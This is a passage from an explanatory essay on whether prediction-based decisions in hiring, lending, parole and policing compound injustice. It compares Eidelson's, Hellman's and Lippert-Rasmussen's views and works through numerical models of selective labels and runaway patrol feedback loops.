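Eidelson allows that racial classifications may be disrespectful by convention, as spitting at someone is. A long history of contempt can make an act insulting even when the person doing it feels no contempt. He thinks this is reason enough to reject racial profiling by the police, even when it is based on accurate statistics. If Americans now understand every racial classification as insulting, that is also a reason against policies like Seattle's. But people can change a convention, and Eidelson argues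 that courts should enforce this one with regret and avoid strengthening it. The Supreme Court has since moved further from his view, ruling against race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

The legal scholar Patrick Shin takes a position between the two. In *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons Over Groups* (2016), he argues that the rules about individual treatment restrict how the law may pursue equality between groups but do not replace that goal.

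Eidelson's answer is effective against the claim that noticing someone's group is disrespectful in itself. It helps less with the question of how much a rejected applicant should have to give up for other people's benefit. His definition of merit partly answers that question, because under it qualifications matter only for the purpose a job serves, and an employer can have other purposes too. But someone who spent years training to meet the advertised requirements may still feel entitled to have the employer apply them.

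### Does imperfect prediction make the pattern worse?

Eidelson also argues that the pattern will be worse in practice than it would be under an employer with perfect foresight. Even the members of a disadvantaged group who would turn out to be among the best will usually look less promising in advance, because they have less in common with the other top performers and more in common with people who do badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point from Grant, who calls it "evidentiary unfairness" that poor people who would repay a loan have trouble showing that they differ from others in their group.

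However, less accurate selection can also weaken the pattern. Eidelson points out in his abstract that "more random" procedures would not reproduce it in the way accurate ones do. A lottery ignores merit and would give two equal-sized groups half the places each. The effect of errors therefore depends on how the selector deals with them.

In a simple case, two groups are the same size, and merit follows a bell curve in each, with a standard deviation of 1. Average merit is 0.25 in the better-off group and −0.25 in the worse-off group. The top tenth of all candidates get places.

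With perfect knowledge, the selector needs a cutoff that 10% of all candidates exceed. That cutoff is 1.32, which is 1.07 standard deviations above the better-off group's average and 1.57 above the worse-off group's. On a bell curve, 14.2% of the better-off group and 5.8% of the worse-off group exceed it, and the average of the two is 10%. The worse-off group gets 5.8 ÷ (14.2 + 5.8), or 29% of the places.

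Suppose the selector sees only a score, equal to merit plus a random error with a variance of 3. Within each group, the score has a variance of 1 + 3 = 4, a standard deviation of 2, and a correlation with merit of 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. A selector who takes the highest scores needs a cutoff of 2.58. This is 1.167 standard deviations above the better-off group's average and 1.417 above the worse-off group's, so 12.2% of the better-off group and 7.8% of the worse-off group get places. The worse-off group's share of places rises to 39%.

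A selector who wants the best possible prediction will also use group membership. Some of a high score is luck, so the best estimate of merit lies between the score and the group's average:

predicted merit = group average + ¼ × (score − group average)

The fraction is ¼ because merit accounts for 1 of the 4 units of variance in the score. For a score of 3, the formula predicts merit of 0.94 for a candidate from the better-off group and 0.56 for one from the worse-off group. The cutoff for predicted merit is 0.72, so only the first candidate gets a place.

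Predictions vary less than merit does, with a standard deviation of ¼ × 2 = 0.5 in each group. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) describes the same effect, in which candidates' expected quality varies less when the evidence about them is noisier. But the group averages are still 0.5 apart, which is one standard deviation for predictions, compared with half for merit and a quarter for raw scores. The cutoff is now 0.94 standard deviations above one group's average and 1.94 above the other's, and the worse-off group gets 13% of the places.

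| How the selector chooses | Better-off group selected | Worse-off group selected | Worse-off group's share of places | Average merit of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 14.2% | 5.8% | 29% | 1.81 |
| Best prediction from score and group | 17.4% | 2.6% | 13% | 0.98 |
| Highest scores, ignoring group | 12.2% | 7.8% | 39% | 0.93 |
| Top tenth of each group by score | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.88 |

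Random error raised the worse-off group's share from 29% to 39%, so it does not make the pattern worse by itself. The share fell to 13% only when the selector used group membership to compensate for a weak score. Eidelson's claim therefore holds for predictors that pick up information about groups, but not for a noisy test that carries no such information beyond the score itself. This fits the reason he gives for the claim, which is about traits that members of a group share.

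Predictors can pick up this information without being given anyone's race or sex. Suppose nine in ten of the better-off group live in the north of a city and nine in ten of the worse-off group live in the south. The best prediction from score and district gives the worse-off group about 22% of the places. If the proportion is eight in ten for both groups, the worse-off group gets about 29%, the same as with perfect knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says machine-learning programs will probably find such traits easily, and gives ZIP codes as an example. Eidelson's claim is therefore more likely to be true of a model with hundreds of inputs than of a single exam.

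The group-based prediction especially disadvantages talented people in the worse-off group. If two candidates, one from each group, both have merit of 1.5, the one from the better-off group needs a score of at least 2.13 to get a place and has a 36% chance of achieving it. The one from the worse-off group needs at least 3.63 and has an 11% chance. If the selector ignored group, each would have a 27% chance.

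Evaluators may add to this disadvantage by choosing what to find out about candidates. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which evaluators chose how much evidence to gather before judging whether a candidate met a standard. Candidates from a group with a low starting chance of meeting it were 6 percentage points less likely to be judged positively when the other group's chance was higher than when it was equally low. Evaluators also wanted more evidence before approving these candidates. The judgements were right on average, but talented candidates from the disadvantaged group were the least likely to be recognised.

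In the calculation, ignoring group membership lowers the average merit of those selected only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.93, and triples the worse-off group's share. Filling half the places from each group lowers average merit only to 0.88. These drops would differ with other numbers and would be larger if the groups were further apart. Eidelson cites advice from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the selected group should keep the most accurate prediction and set a different cutoff for each group. In this example, that can produce the same selection as ignoring group membership, because both methods rank the members of each group in the same order.

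Both groups' scores were equally reliable in this example, but that may not be true in practice. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* suggests that interviewers may be better at judging candidates from groups they know well, and *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models groups whose quality a selector estimates with unequal precision. Suppose merit has the same distribution in two equal-sized groups, but scores correlate 0.8 with merit in one group and only 0.5 in the other. If the selector takes the highest scores, the group with the less reliable scores gets about 75% of the places, because its scores are more spread out and more of them are extreme. That group gets only about 25% if the selector uses the best prediction of merit, so prediction can create a pattern even where the groups have equal merit.

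## Does compounding add a wrong of its own?

When an insurer charges Amy double because her partner abused her, people may object for several reasons. The charge harms a woman who is already badly off, and the insurer makes use of the abuse. If many women are in Amy's position, such charges also widen the gap between women and men. Hellman thinks the insurer does Amy a further wrong by compounding the injustice. Eidelson argues that the other objections leave nothing for compounding to explain.

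He looks for another concern that could explain the unease about one of Hellman's cases, changes the case to remove that concern, and asks whether the unease remains.

### Burdens on people who are already badly off

In all of Hellman's main cases, the person was badly off through no fault of their own before the insurer, employer or state dealt with them. Many people would see this alone as a reason not to burden the person further. Eidelson calls this concern *prioritarian regard*, after the view that helping people matters more the worse off they are.

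Changing Amy's case shows how this concern differs from the anti-compounding principle. Suppose Beth has a hereditary heart condition that gives her the same risk of dying this year as Amy, so she pays the same $200. If Beth's life is going as badly as Amy's, prioritarian regard counts equally against both charges, whereas Hellman's principle counts only against Amy's. Now suppose Amy also insures her house and pays an extra $100 because it stands near a river. The abuse has nothing to do with the river, so this charge doesn't compound it. But the charge still costs Amy $100, and prioritarian regard counts against it just as much. Prioritarian regard also doesn't depend on the insurer's reasons, so it would apply even if the insurer had overcharged Amy by mistake.

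Another version of the insurance case favours Hellman. Suppose a woman's partner abused her, but she is rich and now better off than most of the insurer's customers. Prioritarian regard gives little reason to spare her the extra $100, yet many people would still object to charging her for having suffered abuse, and Eidelson needs another way to explain that objection.

He gives prioritarian regard only a supporting role in justifying discrimination law, because it has no particular connection with race or sex. Idaho's preference for male administrators in *Reed* favoured people who were already better off, but so would a preference for people who had finished high school. Prioritarian regard also gives employers no special reason to help people through hiring. Suppose dropping a test that excludes many disadvantaged applicants would cost an employer 50,000 a year. The applicants who benefited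 would be those who had nearly passed. An employer who cared most about the worst off might do better to keep the test and give them the 50,000.

### What using an injustice expresses

Patrick Shin argues that an employer who uses race or sex as a statistical proxy exploits injustice, since the proxy is useful only because of the conditions that discrimination law is meant to end. Eidelson agrees that exploiting an injustice can seem wrong and asks what explains this, apart from the harm to badly off people and the effect on group inequality. He answers that someone who adjusts their plans to profit from an injustice appears to accept it.

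The appearance may be misleading, since an insurer can condemn domestic abuse and still recognise that it shortens lives. But Eidelson thinks people can reasonably interpret the higher price as a sign of indifference, especially if victims already have reason to suspect that those in power don't take abuse seriously. If the insurer could foresee this reaction and charged the price anyway, that may be further evidence of its attitude. This would explain the objection to charging the rich woman. The insurer's size may matter too. *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, a paper on injustice in predictive models, claims that acquiescence to injustice matters more the more social power one has.

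Eidelson tests his explanation with the case of a wealthy woman who has recently moved to the United States from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalisation about Black candidates' qualifications that holds only because other people have suffered injustice. The rejection doesn't worsen the harm of any earlier wrong to her, so it doesn't compound an injustice in Hellman's sense. Eidelson feels the same unease about this case as about Amy's, and concludes that the unease comes from the employer's apparent acceptance of racial inequality.

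Hellman's suggestion that every woman is at risk of having suffered the injustice behind a correlation would be hard to extend to someone who grew up in another country. But the case only shows that a decision can be troubling in this way without compounding anything. Compounding could still make a decision worse. Suppose the employer also rejects a Black American woman because of the same generalisation, and the state underfunded her school because of racism. The two women are equally well off today. If the second woman has an additional complaint, what the employer expressed cannot explain it, because that was the same for both.

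### Criteria that would be useful anyway

An employer or official can exploit an injustice only if that injustice is what makes their criterion useful. Eidelson argues that many of the decisions Hellman criticises do not meet this condition.

He changes the early-release case, in which the state keeps Charles in prison because his childhood abuse makes him more likely to reoffend. Suppose the state instead gives every prisoner a personality test that would help predict violence even in a world without child abuse. Charles does badly on it, and would have done better if nobody had abused him. Another prisoner gets the same score because of a temperament he was born with. The state keeps both in prison.

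Eidelson sees no special objection to the state's treatment of Charles. The state is concerned with violence, whatever its origins. In his view, it owes Charles what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. Hellman's definition still seems to apply, because the state bases its decision on an effect of the abuse and that decision adds to the harm.

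Eidelson also returns to the shop struggling after a robbery. Suppose a chain has a policy of opening a branch wherever there is unmet demand for its products. The robbed shop can no longer serve all its customers, so the chain moves in. Eidelson thinks that holding back while the shop recovered would be charity, and probably misdirected charity, since other people need the money far more.

This case is awkward for Hellman. The chain opens because of unmet demand that the robbery caused, so her definition seems to cover it. Yet it is hard to believe that the chain has wronged the shopkeeper. She could reply that the chain has a reason not to open, but a very weak one. She could also point out that people accept harm from business competition that they would not accept from a parole board, so the judgment about the chain may not apply to other cases.

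Eidelson's test separates Hellman's two forms of compounding. In the direct form, the proxy is predictive only because of an injustice, as when sex predicts loan default. In the indirect form, the proxy, such as low income, would be predictive even without the injustice. Eidelson's argument is therefore mainly an objection to the indirect form. He accepts that it may not refute Hellman's account of direct sex discrimination, although he suspects that the harm of perpetuating stereotypes explains those court decisions better.

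How much of Hellman's account still applies to predictive models then depends on which predictors they use. Eidelson expects many to be useful regardless of injustice, such as criminal history for predicting reoffending and employment history for predicting job performance. Other predictors depend on injustice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) point out in *Proceed with Caution* that a ZIP code would stop predicting credit risk if the unjust conditions behind the correlation improved. A model with hundreds of inputs probably contains both kinds, so even a lender who accepted Eidelson's argument would have to ask why each input predicts default, which is what Hellman wants lenders to ask.

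### Why should an effect count?

Eidelson also questions where Hellman draws the line. Hellman does not object to someone opening a shop near the robbed one because rents are low, even if the newcomer knows this will worsen the effects of the robbery. But she does object to an employer rejecting Aliyah for lacking skills, even if the employer knows nothing about her underfunded school.

The newcomer is thinking about rent and the employer is thinking about skills, so neither is acting because of the injustice as such. The mixing element is meant to explain how actors involve themselves in a wrong that someone else committed. Eidelson doesn't see how the employer has become involved in the wrong if the newcomer, who may know more about it, has not.

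In Aliyah's case, Hellman argued that the employer decides which skills to require and how much weight to give them. This makes the employer responsible for its decision, but the newcomer is equally responsible for choosing the street, so her argument doesn't explain the difference between the two cases.

A better defence would start from the victim's complaint. The employer rejects Aliyah because of something about her, and she is that way because someone wronged her. This defence would clear the newcomer, who isn't responding to any failing in the shopkeeper, and the chain with the standing policy, which is responding to demand rather than to any failing in its competitor. Hellman would have to narrow her definition to use it, but the result would be easier to believe. It still wouldn't explain why the complaint should depend on injustice, since the employer would hold the same missing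 skills against Aliyah if she had missed school because of an illness.

### Hellman's reply

Hellman replied in the same journal with *Personal Responsibility in an Unjust World* (2021). She agrees that inequality along lines such as race is harmful and that this is an important reason not to entrench it. But she denies that this harm fully explains the unease about algorithmic prediction, and maintains that individual actors also have a reason not to compound injustice.

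Eidelson discusses the reply in a footnote to his article. He reports that Hellman still believes the acts that fit her definition involve a wrong, whatever they might express. She suggests that this may be where their "intuitions lead in different directions" and invites readers to consult their own.

Eidelson welcomes the invitation but thinks readers should examine general principles as well as cases. He follows the philosopher John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people compare their judgements about cases with their principles and revise either until they fit together. Someone who thinks Aliyah's employer has a special reason to hire her must be willing to accept that it matters whether her lack of skill came from injustice or from bad luck. The demand is fair, but Eidelson relies on intuition too. When he says that the unease disappears once the state uses a personality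 test, he is reporting his own reaction, which Hellman's supporters may not share.

Hellman's emphasis on individual actors has an advantage for single decisions. Lending to Ruth would have too small an effect on women's overall access to credit to measure, so Eidelson's argument gives a bank only a tiny reason to lend to her. Hellman's reason concerns what happened to Ruth and is just as strong if she is the only applicant. Eidelson could answer that banks mostly choose rules that affect thousands of people and then apply them to individual cases. That answer is good for a bank with a predictive model but weaker for a small employer who hires one person a year.

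### Lippert-Rasmussen's rival duties

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political philosopher at Aarhus University in Denmark, also doubts that compounding is a separate wrong, but his alternative keeps a role for injustice. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* (2022), he argues that complications in Hellman's definition of compounding require various amendments.

Whether a decision compounds an injustice depends partly on how compounding is defined. Suppose a lender's credit score combines twenty facts about Ruth, and discrimination affected one of them. Whether the lender is compounding an injustice depends on how large a part of the reason that fact has to be, and on whether the lender must know where it came from. The answer can also depend on who counts as a victim. If discrimination kept a man poor and his son therefore grew up without savings, the son may be a victim or just someone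 the discrimination affected.

The wording of the duty also determines how often predictive systems conflict with it. In a second paper, *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* (2022), Lippert-Rasmussen argues that they rarely conflict with some versions. For example, a duty that applied only to people who knew about the injustice would seldom apply to a parole board that sees a risk score of 25% but nothing about the prisoner's childhood.

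Lippert-Rasmussen's main criticism would apply even to a well-worded duty. In the first paper, he argues that a different duty explains the intuitions better, a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. Unlike prioritarian regard, this duty would not cover Beth if her heart condition is just bad luck. Hellman's principle requires a connection between the new harm and the old injustice, but this duty does not, so it would count against the extra charge for Amy's house by the river.

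He adds that people may also have a duty not to implicate themselves in injustice. If he needs this second duty to explain why charging Amy for the abuse seems worse than charging her for the river, he has kept something close to Hellman's mixing element.

The second paper introduces the *proportionality duty*. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, describe it as a duty "not to disadvantage an already unjustly disadvantaged group disproportionally". Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the anti-compounding duty illegitimately gets some of its intuitive appeal from the proportionality duty. Many familiar examples would violate both. When the bank refuses 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, it places a heavier burden on a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged, whatever caused the women's low incomes. The proportionality duty would also count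 against the height rule for prison guards, which Hellman's principle doesn't cover.

A case where the two duties have different implications is more informative. Suppose the bank also lends in a town where a mine has closed, and where 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men earn under 35,000. Only 30 of the women would earn that little without discrimination at work, and only 30 of the men would if the mine had stayed open. The bank refuses all 100 people with low incomes. It refuses women no more often than men, so the proportionality duty seems to give no reason against the rule. Hellman's principle still does, because 20 of the women have low incomes because of discrimination. If those women have a complaint against the bank that the 20 men affected by the closure lack, the proportionality duty cannot explain it.

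In the same paper, Lippert-Rasmussen raises three objections to Hellman's principle. His main one is that people can compound an injustice without showing disrespect. A loan officer might know that discrimination lowered Ruth's pay, regret it and look hard for a way to lend to her safely, then refuse only because she would probably lose the house. His reason is still an effect of the injustice, but he has not treated Ruth with contempt or indifference. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if a respectful refusal like this is wrong, the proportionality duty fully explains why. Disrespect can explain what is wrong with a disrespectful refusal.

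This explanation works better for rules than for single decisions. A rule can burden women disproportionately, but it is hard to say whether one refusal does. If Ruth is the only person who applies for a loan, there is no refusal rate for men to compare with hers. Anyone who thinks she still has a complaint about the officer's respectful refusal needs another explanation, and Hellman's is one possibility.

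### Fair procedures and harmful results

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach give a different reason for thinking that the history behind a risk score matters. They start from the maxim that fair procedures treat like cases alike, and imagine a mortgage lender whose model predicts default very accurately. Applicant A is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a district where lenders once refused to do business because of the residents' race. The district still has underfunded schools and few public amenities. D has not suffered comparable injustice but poses the same credit risk, so the model treats all four alike.

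Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the four cases are not alike in the sense that matters. Under what they call *Wide Procedural Justice*, a procedure must be sensitive to how injustice makes people's situations similar or different. People who use a model must also examine its outputs critically, with the aim of reducing injustice. When the evidence is very uncertain, they should suspend belief and gather more information before acting.

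Like Hellman, they think two people with the same predicted risk can call for different treatment if they came to have that risk in different ways. But they object to a procedure that ignores relevant information, so they do not need to show that the lender has involved itself in someone else's wrong. It is hard to say what the lender should do once it has the information. If A really is likely to default, knowing why won't make the loan safer for her, though it might be a reason to offer different terms or help with childcare.

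Frej Klem Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, argues that indirect discrimination by algorithms is morally bad when and because it causes harm, and rejects fairness between groups as the explanation. Thomsen considers three standards of group fairness: equal rates of favourable decisions, equal accuracy and an equal balance between the two types of error. All three face the *levelling-down* objection that a decision-maker can achieve equality by making one group worse off without helping the other. For example, the bank that refuses 50 women and 30 men could equalise the rates by refusing 20 more men, which would not benefit any woman.

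Thomsen's account has trouble with decisions that seem only to move harm from one person to another. If a bank has money for 120 loans and 200 people apply, it will refuse 80 whatever rule it uses. Thomsen replies that people and groups differ in how vulnerable they are, so the total harm depends on who is refused. A refusal does more damage to someone with no savings than to someone whose parents can help them buy a house. On this view, past injustice is relevant if it has made a person more vulnerable, but so is an illness with the same effect.

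Hellman and Eidelson both use the legal categories of direct and indirect discrimination. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025) that some algorithmic discrimination through proxies is a third form. They do not settle whether compounding is wrong. But if they are right, a justification for the existing rules on direct and indirect discrimination may not cover every case in which a model relies on proxies.

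### Six cases compared

Comparing people who differ only in how they became disadvantaged can help separate these principles. Suppose three women apply for a job mostly done by men. They are now equally badly off, they would do the job equally well, and each scores 65 on a test with a cutoff of 70. Dana's school kept girls out of the technical course. Eve missed the course because of an illness. Faye had a place on it but skipped most of the classes to go surfing.

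The table shows whether each principle gives a reason against the decision, though other reasons could outweigh it. The entries under expression follow Eidelson's view that an employer who ignores a test's effect on a disadvantaged group shows that it is willing to let patterned inequality continue.

| Case | Anti-compounding | Patterned inequality | Prioritarian regard | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
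| Dana: low score because of discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the employer ignores the test's effect on women |
| Eve: same score because of illness | No | Yes | Yes, as much as for Dana | Same as for Dana |
| Faye: same score because of her own choices | No | Yes | Little or none | Same as for Dana |
| Charles: poor personality-test result because of child abuse | Yes | Only if the test keeps a worse-off group in prison more often | Yes, as for others equally badly off | No |
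| Robbed shop: a chain with a standing policy moves in | Yes, because unmet demand is an effect of the robbery | No | Weak | No |
| Wealthy immigrant: rejected because of a group average | No | Yes | Little or none | Yes |

Dana and Eve differ only in the cause of their low scores. If only one job is left, Hellman's principle favours Dana, while the other three principles in the table give the employer no reason to prefer either.

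However, someone can prefer Dana without accepting Hellman's principle. Duus-Otterström and Page (2023), in *Defeating Wrongdoing*, argue that people have a reason to put victims of wrongdoing ahead of victims of bad luck, because doing so secures the value of corrective justice. They treat this value as impersonal, so it can favor Dana even if the employer wouldn't wrong her by turning her down. They also accept that the amount of harm at stake can outweigh this value, so Eve might come first if her illness had left her much worse off.

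Lippert-Rasmussen's duty not to harm the unjustly worse off would also favour Dana. To separate that duty from Hellman's principle, suppose a fourth woman, Gina, has the same score as Eve because of the same illness, but a dishonest landlord also cheated her out of her savings. Injustice has left Gina as badly off as Dana, though it had nothing to do with her score. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty gives no reason to prefer either woman, while Hellman's principle still gives a reason to prefer Dana. The preference for Dana seems much weaker here than it did against Eve, which suggests that it came more from her being unjustly worse off than from the connection between the injustice and her score.

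Faye's case is contested for a different reason. Hiring her would improve women's position in the trade as much as hiring Dana would, so Eidelson's argument applies equally to both. This will seem wrong to people who think the employer owes Dana more. Eidelson can reply that his argument concerns the effects of hiring women, not what each woman deserves. Faye may also have skipped classes because she expected employers to reject women anyway. Discrimination would then have contributed to her score, and her case would be closer to Dana's. The employer sees only her score of 65 and can't tell whether discrimination contributed to it.

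The wealthy immigrant's case separates expression from compounding but not from patterned inequality, since rejecting her also leaves the employer with one fewer Black employee. Suppose the employer instead hires another Black candidate, whose references persuaded it to set the generalisation aside. The workforce then has the same racial make-up as if the employer had hired her. If rejecting her still seems wrong, patterned inequality cannot explain why. The explanation could be what the employer expressed, or its failure to consider her as an individual.

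The disagreement over Charles matters most for prediction, because so many predictors, like the personality test, are useful whether or not an injustice influenced the result. His case is hard to judge because the danger to other people could justify keeping him in prison even if he has a special complaint. That difficulty disappears if the prison's staff, who think calmer students are more likely to finish, use the same test to allocate places on a college course. Charles misses out because of the lasting effects of abuse, and the other prisoner because of the temperament he was born with. Hellman's principle gives the prison an extra reason to find a place for Charles, while on Eidelson's view the prison owes both men the same consideration.

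## Models in which decisions distort the record

The disagreement over Charles concerns an accurate prediction about a man whom abuse changed. Decisions can also lead to false predictions about people who have not changed, because decisions determine which outcomes people see. Models help explain how this happens, because the modeler chooses the true rates and can compare them with what ends up in the data.

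### How a lender shuts out a good group

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into groups, for example by occupation, and stops lending to any group whose recorded default rate is above 20%. One group's true default rate is 10%. If the lender has made ten loans to this group, it stops if three or more borrowers have defaulted, and the chance of that is 7%. With 100 loans on record, it stops only if at least 21 have defaulted, and the chance falls to less than 0.1%.

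A lender with 100 small groups like this one will therefore shut out about seven of them by mistake. Each of the seven will have a recorded default rate of at least 30%, three times the true rate. Those records will stay wrong because the lender makes no more loans that could correct them. If the lender reviews the remaining groups after every ten further loans, the chance of shutting out a good group at some point rises to about 10%. Nearly all of that risk falls within the first 40 loans.

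The opposite mistake, underestimating a group's default rate, corrects itself as the lender makes more loans. A group with a true default rate of 30% has a 38% chance of two or fewer defaults in its first ten loans, so the lender will often continue lending. Over 100 loans, however, the chance of an observed default rate of 20% or less is under 2%.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, show that people and organisations that repeat what has worked become biased against options that look worse at first than they really are. They call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options, which for a lender include groups with few past loans.

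Denrell demonstrates in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that lending less, instead of stopping, reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose two groups both have a true default rate of 10%, but the first ten loans produce three defaults in one group and none in the other. The lender then makes ten more loans to the unlucky group and 90 more to the lucky one. On average, the lender will then have recorded 4 defaults in 20 loans (20%) for the unlucky group and 9 in 100 (9%) for the lucky one. The lender still overestimates the unlucky group's default rate by ten percentage points, but underestimates the lucky group's by only one.

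Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect but has a drawback. A lender who waited for 100 loans before judging any group would almost never exclude a good one, but would also make 100 loans to every bad one.

Hellman's principle might apply if past lenders had refused the group out of prejudice, because the group's short record would then be an effect of injustice. It would not apply if the lender had excluded the group through bad luck alone. Eidelson's argument would apply in both cases, provided the group was socially salient.

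### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The lender's missing repayment data are an example of the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients get the test that would settle their diagnosis.

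A larger sample fixes the bad luck in the lending example, but not if it contains the wrong people. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank that makes money if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank knows applicants' credit scores but not how likely people with each score are to repay, so it begins with a cautious cutoff, collects repayment data and fits a model. It then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. The simulation drew 10,000 scores for each starting cutoff. When the bank started at 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, its final rule was practically useless. The rule also approved black and white applicants at equal rates, so an auditor who checked only for a disparity would have missed the failure.

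A lower starting cutoff gave much better results, but with any fixed cutoff the bank learns nothing about the people who fall below it. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a rule that starts too strict will never reach the best rule if its updates never admit anyone the old rule would have refused. Many common learning methods behave this way once they fit their data perfectly, because they change a rule only in response to errors, and a wrongly refused borrower never appears in the data as an error.

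*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which everyone would repay a loan, but 90% of people have a low score and 10% a high one. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, the weight it gives to the score, which cannot be negative. With complete data, the best weight is zero. But if the lender starts with any weight above zero, it accepts only people with high scores. They all repay, which makes the score look like an excellent predictor, and retraining pushes the weight to the highest value the model allows. The model then gives the other 90% the highest probability of default it can.

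Analysts can distort the record further by filling in missing outcomes badly. According to *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), some sellers of hiring software label everyone who did not get an interview as someone the firm would not have hired. This treats a recruiter's guess as a known outcome. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, recommends marking such outcomes as missing. Even then, analysts cannot safely assume that refused people resemble accepted people with the same file. A judge, for example, may have seen something in court that nobody wrote down, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out.

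This gap in the record also affects tests of whether a system works. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants. One common standard of fairness compares the share of people in each group who would repay and who get a loan. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and the bank lends to 80 of them in one group and 40 in the other. The true difference is 40 percentage points. But an auditor who has repayment data only for borrowers can identify good risks only among people who received loans. The measured lending rate is therefore 100% in both groups, and the measured difference is zero whatever the bank did. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove this and show that two other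 standards can also be fully met among accepted people while a disparity remains in the whole population.

Predicting the missing outcomes can also hide a real disparity. Suppose 60% of one group and 70% of another would repay a loan. The bank refuses half of the first group, and its model overestimates repayment among those refused by 20 percentage points. This adds 10 points (½ × 20) to the first group's apparent rate. If the predictions for the other group are right on average, both groups appear to repay at 70%, even though the first group's true rate is still 60%.

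### Patrols that follow their own records

Lenders get no repayment data on applicants they refuse, while police who patrol one area collect data there and leave other areas unobserved. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model the policing case with an urn, a standard device in probability theory.

A police officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, and the officer visits the matching area that day. The ball is then returned to the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. The model assumes that patrols do not change the amount of crime and that officers find crime at its true rate. These assumptions favour the system because they rule out biased officers.

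Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The next recorded incident has a 60% chance of being in A, which would bring A's share to 61/101, and a 40% chance of being in B, which would leave A with 60/101. The expected share is therefore

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 60%.

The same calculation applies after every later incident, so A's expected share stays at 60%, although the correct figure is 50%. If the officer had chosen an area each day by tossing a fair coin, the new records would have been split about evenly between the two areas.

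The actual share can drift away from the expected one. In the long run it settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40 balls, A's final share will usually be between 55% and 65%. With only 6 and 4, A has a 25% chance of ending up with less than half. The longer the initial record, the less the outcome depends on luck and the more the initial imbalance tends to persist.

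Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 52.4% of the time (11 ÷ 21). But at that split, B produces more than 52.4% of new records, because it gets more visits and each visit is more likely to find a crime. At any split, the odds that a new record comes from B are 1.1 times the odds that a patrol goes there. B's share of patrols therefore keeps rising, even from a start of 40%, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it is certain to approach 100% in the long run.

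The long-run outcome may take a very long time to arrive. Ignoring chance, if A's records grow by some factor, B's grow by that factor to the power of 1.1. From 50 records each, B reaches 60% of the total after about 7,200 incidents, but 90% only after more than a trillion, which is more than any city would ever record. The process is much faster if the system discards old records, as many do. If each period's patrols follow only the previous period's records, B's odds grow by 10% every period and go from even to nine to one in about 23 periods.

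Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should match each area's share of crime, and by that standard the runaway result is a failure. Sending every patrol to B would make sense for a police chief who wanted to find as many crimes as possible. Whatever the goal, the record would be misleading, because anyone who used it to compare the areas would conclude that nearly all the crime was in B.

Residents' reports limit the distortion, because people can report crimes even where the officer is not present. If reports follow the true crime rates and count as much as officers' own discoveries, B's long-run share in this example is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. The risk of distortion is greatest for offences that residents seldom report, such as drug use.

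### Correcting the patrol record

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that officers discover. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the analyst throws away each discovery there with a probability of 90%. In the other area, the probability is 10%. New records then enter the data at these rates:

- area A: 0.9 × A's crime rate × 0.1 = 0.09 × A's crime rate
- area B: 0.1 × B's crime rate × 0.9 = 0.09 × B's crime rate

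The effect of the patrols cancels out, leaving only the crime rates. But if the rates are equal, the analyst discards 82% of all discoveries. A less wasteful method keeps every discovery but gives each one less weight the more often officers visit the area, just as survey statisticians give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

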